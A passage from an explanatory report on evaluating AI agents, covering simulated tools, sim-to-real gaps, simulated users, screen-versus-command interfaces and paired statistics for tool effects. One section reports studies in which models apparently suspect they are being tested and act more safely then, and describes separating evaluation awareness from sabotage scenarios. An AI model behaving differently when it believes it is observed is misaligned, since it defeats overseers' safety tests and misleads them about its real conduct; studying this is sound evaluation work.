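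To make the recordings, people wrote valid calls and ran them on the live services from test accounts. A language model then altered the calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, putting text where a number belonged or combining values that contradict each other, and the team ran these too. A language model used the recordings to write a Python program for each tool. The programs store the user's chats, calendars and events in a structured file, so that later calls reflect earlier changes.

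The fidelity test used all 14 Lark tools and 50 recorded calls, 25 that had succeeded on the real service and 25 that had failed. For each call, the team inferred the state before the call from the recording and loaded it into the simulator. They also tested a simulator that had only the tools' documentation.

| | Simulator based on recordings | Simulator based on documentation alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
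| Valid calls accepted, out of 25 | 23 | 12 |
| Invalid calls rejected, out of 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Agreement with Lark on success or failure | 94% | 58% |
| Similarity of wording (METEOR score, where 1 is the closest match) | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Documentation alone was not much better than guessing, since tossing a coin would have given about 50% agreement. The simulator based on it rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang, Niu and colleagues attributed to invented constraints. An agent tested on that simulator would have lost marks for correct work. It would also have received generic error messages instead of Lark's specific codes, and so had less information for correcting a call.

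The 94% is encouraging, but 50 calls come to fewer than four per tool, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 84% to 98%. Lark is also only one of the benchmark's 12 personal applications. More seriously, the test compared success or failure and the text of the response, but not the resulting state, and the benchmark scores some tasks by what the agent changed in the stored data. A simulator could put a meeting in the wrong person's calendar, return the right confirmation and still score perfectly on this test. A repeat of the test should also compare the resulting state, and should keep the test calls out of the recordings used to write the simulator, which might otherwise just reproduce the answers.

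Another option is to replay the recordings themselves. In *Firefly*, a language model looks for a recorded call that means the same as the agent's call and returns the real output saved with it. In the team's check, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real outputs. Replay is very faithful when the agent follows a recorded route, but if no recorded call has the same meaning, the agent gets an error, which is unfair if it has found another valid route.

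### Four kinds of difference

Robotics researchers have long had to deal with controllers that work in a simulator and fail on a real robot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating software agents in the same way. They define the gap for an agent π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is its score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in the real environment. A positive gap means that the simulation makes the agent look better than it is. They sort the causes by the four elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions: observation, action, transition and reward.

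An observation gap is a difference in what the agent sees. A simulated ledger might return all 3,000 entries at once, while the real system returns the first 100 and a link to the next page. An agent that never follows the link would pass in the simulation but miss most of the entries in the real system. The user's language can also matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Models tended to understand the request and choose the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language when the tool expected English.

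An action gap means that the substitute gives the agent different operations to choose from than the original does. The real accounting system may have three functions with similar names for posting entries, only one of which suits an ordinary invoice. If the simulation has just that one, the agent never has to choose, which can raise its score. The simulation may also lack operations the agent needs, which can lower its score.

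A transition gap is a difference between the substitute and the original in what happens after an action. The real system might save an entry but time out before confirming it, and an agent that retries would then post the entry twice. A simulation that never times out can't reveal this error. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend adding timeouts and incomplete responses to the simulation.

The remaining difference is in reward, or what counts as success. If the real service charges for every exchange-rate lookup, the firm will care how many the agent makes, but a verifier that checks only the final ledger will not count them.

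The paper is a research agenda and takes its figures from other studies, but its four categories help identify what a call-by-call test can miss. Replaying recorded calls reveals differences in transitions and in many observations. It can't show whether an agent would have chosen the right function from a longer list, because the recording already contains the choice, and it doesn't test the verifier. The evaluator has to check these separately, by comparing the lists of available operations and scoring some finished work from the original program.

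### How well language models simulate tools

Researchers have used language models as stand-ins for tools since at least 2023, when Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced *ToolEmu*. GPT-4 simulated the tools, and another language model judged whether the agent had done something risky, so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building each tool. When the team asked people to review the failures it had found, they judged that 68.8% would also be failures in reality, so nearly a third were false alarms. This kind of check can't detect the opposite error, where an agent would do something dangerous with the real tool but not with the simulated one.

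*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) checks models' simulations of tools against correct answers instead of asking for opinions. In each of its 400 samples, a model receives the tool's code, the full state before a call and the call itself, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The correct answer comes from running the code. This task is easier than simulating a tool in a real evaluation, where the model may have to work out the current state from the conversation so far.

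The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the seven models tested, without extended reasoning.

| Model | Reply, when the state changes | State, when nothing changes | State, 1–2 changes | State, 3–6 changes | State, 7–12 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 |
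| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 |
| GLM-5 | 81.7 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 |

All the models were good at recognising when nothing should change, as when a call fails or only looks something up. They did much worse when a call altered the data. When a call made exactly five changes, no model predicted the resulting state correctly more than 4% of the time. Several did better with seven or more changes, mainly because some of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. Extended reasoning made little difference. With it, the models predicted the state correctly for 19% to 25% of the calls that changed something. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would have to test them before relying on them.

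The low reply scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 overstate the problem, because these two often returned the message without the structure around it. That counts as a mismatch but is easy to notice and probably easy to repair. GLM-5's errors are more worrying for an evaluator, because it gave the most accurate replies but got the state wrong about four times in five. At five changes, 90% of its wrong states came with a fully correct reply, so the agent would continue with no sign of the error.

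Some errors came from overlooking side effects. When a call should have created an additional record, such as a log entry, models that got the state wrong usually omitted it. In other cases, models invented rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all rejected three wildlife sightings for having invalid latitudes, though the latitudes were valid and the code accepted them. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to analyse one company's shares, it also wrote a full analysis of Sony. On another sample, it reported that a task was already complete, though the state it had just received listed the task as in progress.

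The exact-match rule also counts some trivial errors as failures. In one sample, checking a one-time password changes five values, including the time of the check. All seven models failed this sample, but Qwen3.5 got every value right except the time, which was off by about 34 seconds. No model can work out the exact time from the code. Timestamps and other values created while the code runs appear in roughly a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so the scores somewhat understate how useful the simulations would be.

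A language model is poorly suited to tracking a simulation's state, so it makes more sense to have the model write a program that does this, as Wang, Niu and colleagues did for Lark. If the simulation still needs a language model while it runs, the evaluator can limit it to writing text that nothing else depends on.

### From single calls to whole runs

Small error rates add up over a long task. If 98% of calls to a substitute match the original and a run takes 50 calls, the chance that the whole run matches is

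0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

assuming that mismatches occur independently. Almost two thirds of the runs would then contain at least one mismatch. For 90% of runs to match throughout, about 99.8% of the calls would have to match.

Mismatches are rarely independent. A simulated accounting system might handle everything correctly except foreign currencies. Runs that use only the firm's own currency would then match throughout, while a run full of foreign-currency invoices might go wrong on every entry. Errors in the system's state also persist. If the simulation posts an entry to the wrong month, every later total for that month will be wrong too.

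Actions chosen in a simulation can still succeed in the real environment when some simulated steps don't match it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to simulate several text environments. They measured how often single steps matched the real environment and how often actions that agents took in the simulation succeeded when replayed in the real one. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the simulator reproduced 70.6% of single steps exactly. At that rate, only about 3% of ten-step runs would match throughout if mismatches were independent. Yet the replayed actions succeeded 92% as often as actions the agents took in the real game. In WebShop, an online shop for testing agents, more single steps matched (79.1%), but the replayed actions succeeded only 67% as often as actions taken there directly.

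The likely reason is that the mismatches differed in kind. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so a different wording counts as an error but does no harm. WebShop's search results are much harder to predict, and an agent that chooses a product from an invented results page may not find it in the real shop.

For the ledger, a different reference number is harmless if nothing uses it later, and a differently worded error message is harmless if the agent still understands the problem. A mismatch changes the result when it leads the agent to a wrong choice that it doesn't correct, or when it alters something the verifier checks. The simulated `post_entry` function that accepts entries for a closed month could change the result with a single call, even if the other 49 calls in the run matched the original.

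The chance that a run's result changes depends heavily on what proportion of mismatches matter. Suppose again that 2% of calls mismatch. If one mismatch in twenty is enough to change the result, the chance of a changed result in a 50-call run is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)⁵⁰, or about 5%. If one in two is enough, the chance is about 39%. The fidelity score is 98% in both cases. An evaluator can narrow the range by examining mismatches individually, starting with calls that write data or produce something the verifier reads.

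Running whole tasks with both the original and the substitute is a more direct test. *Gecko* (2026), which simulates tools so that agents can improve their calls before making them for real, reports one such comparison. A language model judged from the record of each run whether the task had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases.

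Evaluators who only want to compare models may only need a substitute to preserve the ranking. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on the same 50 tasks with live tools and with tools simulated by a language model. They report a rank correlation of 0.883, where 1 would mean an identical order, and conclude that the simulation can reliably replace the live tools. Comparing the simulation with the live scores after the first turn of each task gives 0.883, but comparing it with the overall scores on the main leaderboard gives only 0.60. GPT-5.2 came third in the simulation and seventh on that leaderboard. With nine models, either correlation could change a good deal if two or three of them swapped places.

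Matching averages can also hide differences. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks in Excel and 60 in Calc, it may have passed the same 60 in both, or it may have passed ten only in Excel and ten others only in Calc. The evaluator should compare the results task by task, with several trials of each task.

### What happened when people replaced simulated users

The most thorough comparison of whole runs concerns simulated users rather than simulated programs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared the results with those from 31 language models in the same role, keeping the agent, tasks and scoring rule the same.

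The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were more cooperative and tended to provide all the details at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the role-play instructions. The size of the gap may differ in other settings, because the people were also playing a role and the main comparison used only one agent.

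An evaluator can't use these figures to estimate how much a simulated accounting system inflates a score, because politeness doesn't apply to software and software makes different kinds of mistakes. A tool simulated by a language model could still make a task easier in a similar way, for example by accepting a vague account name that the real system would reject.

The study's advice on method applies better to software. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. An evaluator could similarly run every task in the substitute and repeat perhaps one in ten in the original, including the tasks that depend most on the program.

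### When models notice that the setting is artificial

Even a substitute that responds correctly may look like a test. For example, the customer names may be too neat, or a simulated bank may have only three accounts. If a model notices and behaves differently, its score no longer measures how it would behave in deployment.

*SayDo* (2026) measured how often language models appeared to suspect a test while controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested this suspicion in 19% of those with a single response and in 6% of those where the model kept acting on feedback. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely remarked that the surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

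DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a simulated safety test would make the model look safer than it is. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model carried out an instruction despite reasoning that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be the correct answer. For office work, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a model might take less care with a payment it believes is fake, or more care because it believes someone is grading it.

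A model may suspect that it is being evaluated because of the software or because the task itself seems unlikely. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a way to separate these causes. The researchers took tasks from the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them again in the software used for evaluations. They then measured how well models could tell evaluation from real use. If a model is more suspicious of the same everyday task in the evaluation software than in Claude Code, the software is responsible, whereas if it is more suspicious of a sabotage scenario than of an everyday task when both run in the evaluation software, the scenario is responsible.

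An evaluator could show a model records of the September update to the month-end workbook, some from the firm's real system and some from the substitute, and ask which ones come from a test. If the model can tell, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model works differently when it thinks it is being tested.

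## Measuring how much of a score comes from the tools

Comparing a substitute's responses to individual calls with the original's can expose the substitute's errors, but it can't show how much those errors lower an agent's score. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same agents on the same tasks with each set of tools. The method also works for other changes, such as giving an agent typed commands instead of a screen.

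### Two models and two sets of tools

The evaluator keeps the tasks, starting states, verifiers and time limits fixed and changes only the tools. Testing one model this way is enough to show how much the tools affect that model's score, and testing a second shows whether the effect is as large for another model.

Suppose that models A and B each work with tools 1 and with tools 2. S(model, tools) is again the share of trials passed. Then

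tool effect for A = S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)

model effect with tools 1 = S(B, 1) − S(A, 1)

interaction = [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)]

The interaction is how much more model B gains than model A from switching to tools 2. If it is zero, the gap between the two models is the same with either set of tools. Otherwise the effect of the tools depends on the model, so any figure for that effect has to be reported with the model it applies to.

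*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on Android phones. The agents controlled the phone through typed commands and never saw its screen. They attempted the tasks once with a plain command shell and once with four added tools for querying databases and for finding, reading and writing files. The table gives the pass rates in one harness, Terminus-2.

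| | Shell only | Shell and four tools | Tool effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% | +14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% | +0.9 |
| Claude's lead | +10.0 | −3.4 | −13.4 (interaction) |

Claude leads by ten points with the shell alone and falls slightly behind once both models have the tools. The small reversal may be chance, since Claude's score with the tools had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs, but the loss of its ten-point lead is much larger than that. Gu and colleagues trace part of GPT-5.3 Codex's gain to quotation marks and similar characters, which have special meanings in a shell. Agents often got these characters wrong in plain commands, but the four tools handled them automatically, so a model that already gets them right has less to gain from the tools.

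The harness can matter as much as the tools. With only the shell, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 58.9% of the tasks when run in the Terminus-2 harness, 67.5% in Claude Code and 69.5% in mini-swe-agent. If the team had changed the harness along with the tools, they could have mistaken a harness difference of up to 10.6 points for an effect of the tools.

### How certain a difference is

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 workbook tasks in Excel and 50 in Calc. Whether the ten-point difference is convincing depends on which tasks it passed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the formulas for a task-by-task comparison. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores on task i with the two sets of tools, dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ is the paired difference. Over n tasks, the mean difference d̄ has the standard error

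SE(d̄) = s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the mean. Pairing usually makes the interval narrower, because

Var(d̄) = (s_x² + s_y² − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n

Hard tasks tend to be hard with either program, so the covariance is positive and subtracting it reduces the variance. An evaluator who treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated tasks leaves out the covariance and usually gets an interval that is too wide.

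For pass-or-fail results the calculation is simpler, because only the tasks with different results matter. If b tasks pass only in Excel and c only in Calc,

d̄ = (b − c) / n and SE(d̄) ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the agent passes 10 tasks only in Excel and none only in Calc, then b = 10 and c = 0, and the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 3. If it passes 30 tasks only in Excel and 20 only in Calc, the difference is still 10 points, but the standard error is 7, so the true difference could easily be zero. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, also uses only b and c.

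Jarmak shows how misleading a single trial of each task can be. In a comparison on five tasks, one configuration led by 0.054 after one run, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the lead on that one task had disappeared. The sample is still only five tasks, so the evaluator should average the trials for each task first and then apply the formula to the five averages.

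The evaluator can also estimate the interaction from paired results, by subtracting one model's tool effect from the other's on each task and applying the same formula to the differences. If the two tool effects are independent and equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either effect. For the same precision, testing whether Excel helps one model more than another therefore takes about twice as many tasks as testing whether it helps a given model.

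These measurements work only if the agent gets the same task each time. Jarmak abandoned the pairing in one planned experiment because one configuration received a transformed copy of the code and the other received the original, although both tasks had the same name. A similar problem would arise if an evaluator converted the month-end workbook to LibreOffice's own format for the Calc runs only, because the difference in scores would then include the effect of any damage from the conversion.

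### Screen against commands on 440 tasks

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest matched comparison of interfaces, with 440 tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, GIMP, FreeCAD and the audio editor Audacity. The team took tasks from an existing benchmark and rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, because the old ones often named menus. They removed tasks that had no real counterpart in one of the interfaces, added others for balance and checked the set by hand. Agents received the same instruction and starting state with either interface, and the same code checked the final state. The scores are full pass rates, meaning a task counted as passed only if every check passed.

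Screen agents saw screenshots of a Linux desktop and could only click, drag, scroll and type. They could not open a terminal. Command agents had to use CLI-Anything, a public collection of ready-made commands for each application. They could use the shell to find and run these commands and to look at files, but not to edit them directly. If no command could do the job, they had to declare the task infeasible. The team set these limits in the agents' instructions.

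The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. That comparison involves two different models, however, and GPT-5.5 had no screen run. Three models worked both ways:

| Model | Screen | Commands | Screen minus commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 23.9 |

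For GPT-5.4 the screen is worth 34.8 points, more than three times the difference between the two best agents. GPT-5.5 scores 23.9 points more than GPT-5.4 with commands, which conceals most of the interface's effect:

59.1 − 48.2 = 34.8 − 23.9 = 10.9

GPT-5.4 passed 260 tasks on the screen and 107 with commands. The published totals don't show which tasks it passed both ways, but they do limit the standard error of the 34.8-point difference. The standard error is 2.3 points if all 107 tasks are among the 260, and 4.0 points if the two sets overlap as little as possible. With the larger error, the 95% interval runs from about 27 to 43 points.

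The choice of interface also changes the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10.0 points when both use the screen but trails by 0.9 points, or four tasks, when both use commands, a change of 10.9 points. Anyone who saw only the command scores would conclude that the three models were about equally capable. A better plan doesn't help an agent when its commands can't carry out a needed operation.

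However, GPT-5.5 passed almost twice as many tasks with the same commands, so the commands did not limit scores to about 25%. In LibreOffice Writer, it passed 25 of 39 tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 2. Unless GPT-5.5 broke the rule against editing files, most of the necessary operations must have been possible with the commands, and GPT-5.4 failed to find or combine them. In the command tests, the OpenAI models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the Claude models ran in Claude Code, so the near-tie between GPT-5.4 and Claude reflects both the models and their harnesses.

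### What went wrong with the commands

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 80 randomly chosen failures from the best agent on each side and assigned each a main cause. On the command side, they attributed 75 failures (93.8%) to missing operations or commands that did not work as documented. In one FreeCAD task, for instance, an agent had to change the labels of four objects. The supplied tool tried to read the file as if it were in the tool's own project format and crashed. The agent found no other permitted way to change the labels and declared the task infeasible.

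A few failures have more to do with the verifier. One task asked for a sphere with the label "Planet". A person who adds a sphere through FreeCAD's menus gets an object with the internal name "Sphere" and then changes the label. The command agent made an object with the internal name "Planet", and the verifier failed it because it checked for "Sphere", though the instruction had not mentioned internal names. Using the same verifier for both sides can therefore still favour one of them, if the verifier's author had that side's defaults in mind.

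Screen agents, by contrast, went wrong in carrying out a sequence of steps in 61.3% of the sampled failures, and in the rest they could not find the right control. Building a four-page diagram in draw.io took so many clicks that they ran out of steps, while command agents added the shapes directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to include the menu paths and dialogs. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task, so very few of its failures came from not knowing where the menus were.

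The team repaired the commands to measure how much their gaps mattered. GPT-5.5 compared each verifier's code with the existing commands, made the necessary additions and fixes, and tested the result against the verifier's checks. With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 passed 305 tasks (69.3%), up from 212. Because the model, harness and tasks stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the tools better than any other in the study, although the repair also improved the commands' documentation.

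The gains varied widely between programs. The combined pass rate for the reference manager Zotero and the note-taking program Obsidian rose from 22.4% to 81.6%, while the rate for Chrome stayed at 35.3%. In spreadsheets, the number of tasks passed fell from 17 to 15 out of 36, which may well be chance. Both counts were below the 22 that GPT-5.4 passed using the screen.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call 69.3% an upper bound because the repair used the verifier. A developer who doesn't know how the tasks will be checked would add some unnecessary commands and leave out others that matter. Using the verifier is like reading the finance director's checklist for the September workbook and writing one command for each item, and those commands might fail in October. The bound applies only to repairing the commands for GPT-5.5 on these tasks. A newer model, or an agent that can write its own code,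 might exceed it.

### Coverage of checks and coverage of tasks

The team also went through the checks in each application's verifier and found that the original commands could reliably satisfy 37.6% of them. Yet GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% of the tasks with those commands, even though a single failed check fails the whole task.

If checks were spread evenly over the tasks, this would be nearly impossible. Tasks in the benchmark that the team started from have 6.9 checks on average. If each check had an independent 37.6% chance of being within reach, the share of tasks with all their checks within reach would be about

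0.376^6.9 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand.

The two percentages differ because they count different things. Coverage is the share of checks that the commands can satisfy, and tasks rely on some checks far more than others. If the commands can satisfy four of an application's ten checks, and half the tasks need only those four, an agent can pass half the tasks with 40% coverage. Some checks also pass without any command, because they only confirm that the agent has left an existing object alone. The team counted partly working commands as not covering a check, although such a command may be enough for a particular task.

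Coverage of checks therefore helps identify what needs repair but is a poor predictor of the score. The number of tasks in which every required operation is possible is a better predictor, though it gives only an upper limit. After the repair, the commands covered every check, but GPT-5.5 still failed 135 tasks because it also had to choose the right commands and combine them.

The study changes the interface but nominally keeps the program the same. Its spreadsheet tasks use LibreOffice Calc with both interfaces, so they can't show what an agent would gain from Excel. An evaluator could test this by running the same workbooks in Calc and Excel, using both the screen and scripts in each. Comparing the four scores would separate the effect of Excel from the effect of scripting, and would show whether Excel helps more with one interface than with the other.

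### Why other comparisons came out differently

The 440 tasks come mainly from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which includes a smaller comparison of its own. That comparison excluded applications whose tasks did not suit commands, leaving 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of them on the screen and 67.2% with commands, a difference of 5.8 points instead of 23.9. Here the command agent could also use the ordinary shell and write Python scripts, so it could work around a missing command. It averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 on the screen.

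The smaller difference is to be expected if coverage was the main problem, but the two studies also used different tasks. The screen may not have been better at all on the 343 tasks, because the standard error of the 5.8-point difference could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on how far the passed tasks overlap. The results for individual tasks would determine the standard error, which is a good reason to publish them.

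Gu and colleagues compared coding agents, which control a phone through commands, with agents that tap and swipe. They tested them on AndroidWorld and on 117 tasks from MobileWorld, a harder benchmark. On both, the best command agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, beat GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best screen agent that they could run themselves. The two agents used different models as well as different interfaces, although Gu and colleagues say that only the interface varies. The command agent used a general frontier model, while the screen agent used a smaller model trained for screens. The result therefore shows that command agents can compete with screen agents, but it doesn't show how many points the commands add.

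The team also looked for a way to complete each task with commands, and found one for 103 of the AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the MobileWorld tasks. The remaining tasks include copying text from a photographed receipt and recording sound. They then wrote 45 new tasks that suit commands, such as deleting every file of one type or finding the three largest expense categories.

| Tasks | Best screen agent | Best command agent | What the command agent could use |
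| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | Ready-made commands |
| The same, after repair | 59.1% | 69.3% | Repaired commands |
| Wei and colleagues, 343 tasks | 75.2% | 67.2% | Ready-made commands, shell and Python |
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 69.3% | 71.8% | Shell and added tools |
| AndroidWorld, 103 solvable by commands | 71.6% | 80.9% | Shell and added tools |
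| MobileWorld, 117 tasks | 43.2% | 51.9% | Shell and added tools |
| MobileWorld, 101 solvable by commands | 38.1% | 60.1% | Shell and added tools |
| 45 tasks written to suit commands | 33.3% | 68.9% | Shell |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On the 101 MobileWorld tasks that commands can solve, the command agent leads by 22 points. The totals imply that the screen agent passed about three quarters of the other 16. If x is the share of tasks that commands can't solve, the difference in percentage points is

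screen − commands = −22(1 − x) + 75x

In MobileWorld, x is about 14%, and agents score almost 9 points higher with commands than with the screen. If x were 23%, the two scores would be equal, and above that the screen score would be higher, with no change in how the agents perform. Whoever chooses a benchmark's tasks also sets x, often without knowing it.

Missing commands can also skew a comparison between agents that use a screen and agents that use commands. If the evaluator supplies only ready-made commands and leaves out one that a task needs, the agent can't complete the task, even if a person could solve it in a shell. In the 440-task study, missing commands raised x, and the repair lowered it again. A claim that agents work better with a screen, or with commands, therefore needs to name the tasks and the commands supplied. The accountant should check whether a script can perform each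 step of the September update before deciding that the agent doesn't need to see Excel.

### When feedback and tools change together

Evaluators sometimes report a large gain from a set-up that differs from the simpler one in several ways. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested language models on a standardized exam in the use of Microsoft Office. The models scored 36.6% when they wrote code in a single pass. Coding agents scored 68.8%, but they could also run their code and see the result, make repairs and use a wider range of tools, and they had more software around the model to organise the work. The 32-point gain is the combined effect of all these differences.

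Extra attempts alone might account for a good part of the 32 points. If a model passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.366 this is about 60%. The actual gain would be smaller, because real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks and the agent has to identify which attempt was right. Nobody can credit the wider Office tools with the 32 points until someone has run the agent with the old tools and more attempts.

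Jarmak recommends removing one component at a time. For the Office exam, an evaluator could do four sets of runs using the same model and number of attempts, with and without feedback from running its code, and with and without the wider tools. Feedback and tools may well interact, since an agent that can't see an error message may gain little from a more powerful command. In that case, the tools will seem to raise the score more if the evaluator adds them after the feedback than before it.

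More tools and more attempts can also make results worse. *Mind the Gap* found that coding agents did worse than single-pass models on some tasks because repeated debugging spoiled correct output. An average gain can hide such losses, which would matter to a finance department.

A buyer who will get the whole package may need only the combined figure. But that figure is misleading as evidence that the agent needs Office automation, or that last year's models were poor at Office.

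### Tasks that the agent can solve without the tool

If an agent computes September's totals without a tool, or in Python, its score doesn't measure the value of Excel, even if Excel was open the whole time. Jarmak describes a benchmark task that looked ideal for testing a tool, but an agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool once. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because agents with and without the tool had in effect received the same treatment. Including tasks where agents don't use the tool brings its average effect closer to zero. If only 40 of 100 tasks involve the tool, and it raises the pass rate on those by 15 points, the average effect over all 100 is 6 points.

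A buyer who wants to know what a licence will add to the office's work needs the 6, whereas a tool's developer is more interested in the 15. Jarmak advises evaluators to run a pilot, record whether the agent uses the tool, and fix the rule for dropping tasks before looking at the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the tasks on which the tool did badly. An unused tool can still affect the outcome, because the model has to read its description.

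An agent may call a tool it doesn't need. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. One agent, asked what a glove was made of, wrote code that only displayed the original image again, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly right away.

The team tested two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, comparing each with the same agent told not to write code and with a separate model trained without tool use. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two comparison models. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

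These percentages do not by themselves show that the tools were useless. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 problems without a tool, and the same 70 plus 5 more with it. It could solve 93% of those 75 problems without the tool, but the tool still added five points to its score. The percentages are also calculated with two chances to solve each problem without tools. The relevant measure is the number of problems solved only with the tool minus the number solved only without it.

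Guo and colleagues report this too. They compared each agent's results on the problems where it called a tool with the same agent's results without tools.

| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right both ways | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Net effect of the tool, in points | −0.1 | +0.5 |

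For these two agents on these problems, the tools' average net effect is close to zero. DeepEyesV2's tools changed the outcome of almost one problem in five, but broke about as many as they repaired. Thyme's results on mathematical and logical problems are an exception. Its tools repaired 22.0% of these cases and broke 3.3%, a net gain of almost 19 points, though this figure comes from only 123 problems.

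To separate the effect of calling a tool from the effect of its result, the team also kept the code that the agent had written but replaced the result with an empty placeholder before the agent answered. DeepEyesV2's scores usually stayed close to those with working tools, so writing the call may itself affect the model's answer. An evaluator who suspects this of an agent in Excel could blank out the recalculated values and see whether the answers change.

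On problems that do need outside help, tools can make a large difference. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tools for finding objects in images, measuring depth, searching the web and running code. The models' average scores over 22 benchmarks rose by 9.7 to 12.6 points, with GPT-6 Astra gaining 9.9. Astra's score rose from 28.0% to 53.7% on MMSearch-Plus, where the model has to look things up. It rose less on RealWorldQA, from 87.6% to 92.2%, but there the picture usually contains the answer and Astra had little room to gain more.

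The harness changed along with the tools, since *OpenVLHarness* also stores images and measurements for later steps and presents results in a form the model can read. These differences may affect scores considerably. GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.8% without tools. With tools, it averaged 56.5% in this harness and 43.8% in Codex, a gain of almost 11 points and a loss of 2. The figures for both GPT-6 models come from single runs.

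An evaluator can find the tasks that need a tool by running the agent without the tool and keeping the tasks the agent fails. Measuring how much the tool helps on those tasks then requires new runs without it. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 tasks half the time, with or without Excel. It will fail about 50 of them in the first run without Excel. If the evaluator then gives it Excel for those 50, it will pass about 25, and Excel will seem to have raised the pass rate from 0% to 50%. The agent would also pass about 25 in a second run without Excel.

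## Checking whether agents use the software they are given

An agent may do the September update in Python even when the workbook is open in Excel on its computer. To find out whether the agent used the original program, the evaluator has to check the record of the run and the files.

### What agents did with professional software

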